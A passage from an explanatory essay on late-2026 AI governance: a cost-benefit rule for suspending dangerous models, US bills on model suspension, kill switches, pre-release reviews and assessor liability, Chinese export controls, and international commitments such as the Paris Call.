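*p* > *H*/(*H* + *C*).

Suppose a mistaken suspension costs $5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, officials should act when its probability exceeds about 0.5 per cent. If it would cost $1 billion, the minimum that counts under either bill, they should wait until they are 83 per cent sure. A court that required a probability of more than 50 per cent would act far too late in the first case and too readily in the second. The standard of proof should therefore fall as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

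Expiry dates also help by reducing the cost of a mistaken suspension. If a suspension lasted long enough to cost $50 billion, the probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would have to be about 5 per cent to justify it.

The calculation depends on officials being honest. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, though he agrees that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody can. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but says a president who disliked a particular company could misuse the stronger powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its disputes with the administration.

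In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court later, because some AI mistakes are permanent. This order is better when a catastrophe really is close, because a developer can resume work after a mistaken 45-day suspension, but a judge who refuses to stop a dangerous model may get no chance to reconsider. The hearing and the expiry dates in the FRONTIER Act address much of the concern about abuse, though a hostile administration could keep making new findings.

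Even *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, so an order would not stop a stranger who had already downloaded an open model. Neither bill would do much about a gradual growth in dependence on AI, because no single incident would make the danger imminent.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors. The bill would protect these assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms would take the job, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also gives assessors less reason to be careful and leaves the licence as the main way to discipline them. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register but not to be licensed. Bullock fears that evaluators would compete to offer developers the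 cheapest and least demanding audits.

Other bills set different defaults. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review could take up to 60 days and that a developer could generally release the model if the government missed its deadline. This default is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, but not for published weights.

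The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not apply to the break-in that prompted it. By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills.

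### Rules across borders

China's draft export controls, published in October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The exemption is in practice a concession that a government cannot recall what anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls therefore have to work at other points. The Chinese draft also does not cover access through websites and apps, the kind a developer can most easily withdraw.

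International agreements are much weaker than national laws. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help one company avoid another's mistake, but a company that discovered a serious danger would not have to stop.

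Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The scientists who wrote the 1974 letter could stop their own experiments while they worked out the rules, but Guterres has to persuade governments and companies that will keep building more powerful models while they negotiate.
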